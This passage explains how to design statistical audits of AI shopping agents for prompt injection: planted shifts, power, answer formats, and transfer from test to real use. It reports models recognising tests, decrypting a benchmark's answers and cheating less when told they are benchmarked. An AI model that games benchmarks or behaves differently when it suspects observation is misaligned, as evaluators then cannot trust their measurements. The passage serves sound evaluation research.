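For the laptop audit, the planted shift should be about 8 points. The evaluator can start with placebo pairs in which the agent picks the Alder 30% of the time and randomly label one run in each pair "injected". The evaluator then changes the recorded answer to the Alder in 11.4% of the labelled runs that picked another laptop. Since 70% of runs picked another laptop, this adds 0.70 × 11.4 ≈ 8 points. Recovering the shift once proves little, because with 250 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, the estimate could easily fall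 anywhere between 2.5 and 13.5 points. But the evaluator can repeat the procedure 1,000 times with new random labels, which takes very little compute. The share of repetitions that give a significant result estimates the audit's power, which should be about 80% here.

Changing recorded answers tests only the statistics. To test the scoring as well, the evaluator can tell the agent, through its trusted instructions, to recommend the Alder in a randomly chosen 11.4% of the runs in one arm. This also raises the expected rate from 30% to 38%, but the scorer has to find the extra recommendations in ordinary prose. Neither version tests whether the agent reads the page with the injection, so the evaluator still needs to record which pages the agent opened.

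The evaluator should also ask for the answer in more than one format. For example, the agent could name its first choice in some pairs, rate each laptop in others, and put one in a shopping basket in the rest. If the agent is allowed to call two laptops equally good, and does so whenever their specifications match, the audit must use laptops that differ to show which one the agent would choose. If two formats give different results, averaging them would hide the difference. The evaluator should give more weight to the format that real users see, and use the other result to show how far the finding extends.

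### Models that recognise tests

Laboratories have reported several signs in 2026 that their models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appear to be largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

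A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, may be more affected. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

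OpenAI's models show similar signs. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and says readers should consider such results alongside the findings on test awareness. These percentages come from different measures and tests, so they don't show which company's models are more aware. They also don't measure how awareness affects a recommendation shift.

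### When a measured shift is a lower bound

An evaluator might argue that an audit's result is conservative when the agent recognizes the test. If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, it will resist the injection more in the audit than in real use, so the true shift would be at least as large as the measured one.

Suppose the agent recognises the test in half of the runs, and the injection causes an 8-point shift in the other half. The measured shift is the average of the shifts in the two halves.

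| What the agent does when it recognises the test | Shift in recognised runs | Measured shift | Shift in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the injection more | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Behaves as usual | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Follows the injection more | 14 | 11 | 8 |

The argument fails in the case in the last row, which recognition could plausibly produce. OpenAI warns that a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Such a model would follow a planted instruction more readily in an audit than in a real shop. Recognising a test also may not make a model more careful. In the BrowseComp cases, Opus 4.6 responded to recognising the test by finding the answers in an unintended way.

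Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. So the argument for a lower bound might hold for one model and not for its predecessor. The experiment took only a couple of days, peralice calls it tentative, and cheating on a task is a different behaviour from following an injection.

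This design would work well in an injection audit, because the evaluator controls which pairs include a sentence saying that the task is a test. Half of the pairs include it, and the evaluator compares their shift with that of the rest. If the sentence reduces the shift from 8 points to 3, recognition probably suppresses the effect of the injection, which supports treating the measured shift as a lower bound. If the shift rises, the audit may overstate the danger. If it doesn't change, either the agent ignores such cues or it had already recognised the test. As with other interactions, this comparison needs about four times as many runs as estimating the average shift.

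Sorting the runs by whether the agent mentioned a test would be less reliable. The injection itself may make the agent suspect a test, so sorting this way would repeat the mistake of comparing only the runs that opened a particular page.

The evaluator also has to distinguish an agent that recognises a test from one that recognises an attack. An agent that notices a strange instruction on a page and trusts the seller less would do the same for a real user, so the estimate should include that resistance. The audit becomes unrepresentative only when the artificial setting itself makes the agent suspicious.

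Even when recognition reduces the shift, the lower bound applies only to the injection and setting that the evaluator tested. It also applies to the true average in the audit, not to the estimate, so the evaluator still has to report the confidence interval.

### From the test to real use

An evaluator's injections may be stronger or weaker than the ones agents encounter in practice. Rewriting an injection until it works on the agent under test may overstate the usual danger, and using a single crude command may understate it. If the effect varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, an audit with one wording estimates the average effect with a standard error of at least 5 points, however many runs it uses. With ten wordings chosen at random, the error from wording falls to about 1.6 points.

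Real examples can make the choice of wordings less arbitrary. Lukk based the length and content of the aid requests on 1.29 million fundraising campaigns and averaged the results over 15 scenarios, although one person wrote all the scenarios. An evaluator could similarly draw on the reputation manipulation attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, although few of these would be disguised as ordinary sentences. An attacker who measures results may also have switched to something more effective by the time the audit ends.

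Results from a synthetic shop can be misleading even if the agent responds to each page exactly as it would in real life. The agent might read the injected page in 90% of runs in a small test shop but in 20% on the real web. If recommendations shift by 10 points in the runs where it reads the page, the overall shift would be 9 points in the test and 2 in real use. If the audit reports the share of runs in which the agent reads the page separately from the shift in those runs, other people can substitute their own estimate of that share. Real pages also contain material that test pages often lack. Lukk notes that even the disguised aid requests had no images, fundraising targets or records of earlier donations.

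Results from one model may not apply to another from the same company. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, the small Llama 3.1 model favoured black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 had a gap of only 0.16 points, which chance could explain. Auditing a smaller model is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the model customers use.

Simulated users are probably the weakest part of the audit. In the experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the models playing the user accepted the target at very different rates even with neutral text. An acceptance rate from such a study may reflect the simulated user's behavior more than people's. The assistant's first recommendation avoids this problem because it comes before the user reacts. To learn how people respond, a researcher could show saved recommendations from both arms to human volunteers and record what they choose.

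A company with its own agent can avoid some of these problems by replaying real requests, with the users' permission. It runs each request several times with the saved pages as the agent first received them, and several times with any instructions to AI systems removed. The tasks, pages and injections are real, and no customer receives a manipulated answer because of the test. But injections are rare. If 2% of requests involve one and it causes an 8-point shift, the average shift over all requests is 0.16 points, which would take about 1.3 million runs per arm to detect. If the company replays only requests whose pages contain text that looks like an instruction, and chooses them before seeing the answers, about 550 runs per arm could be enough. The replay would then miss any injection that the company's search failed to recognise.
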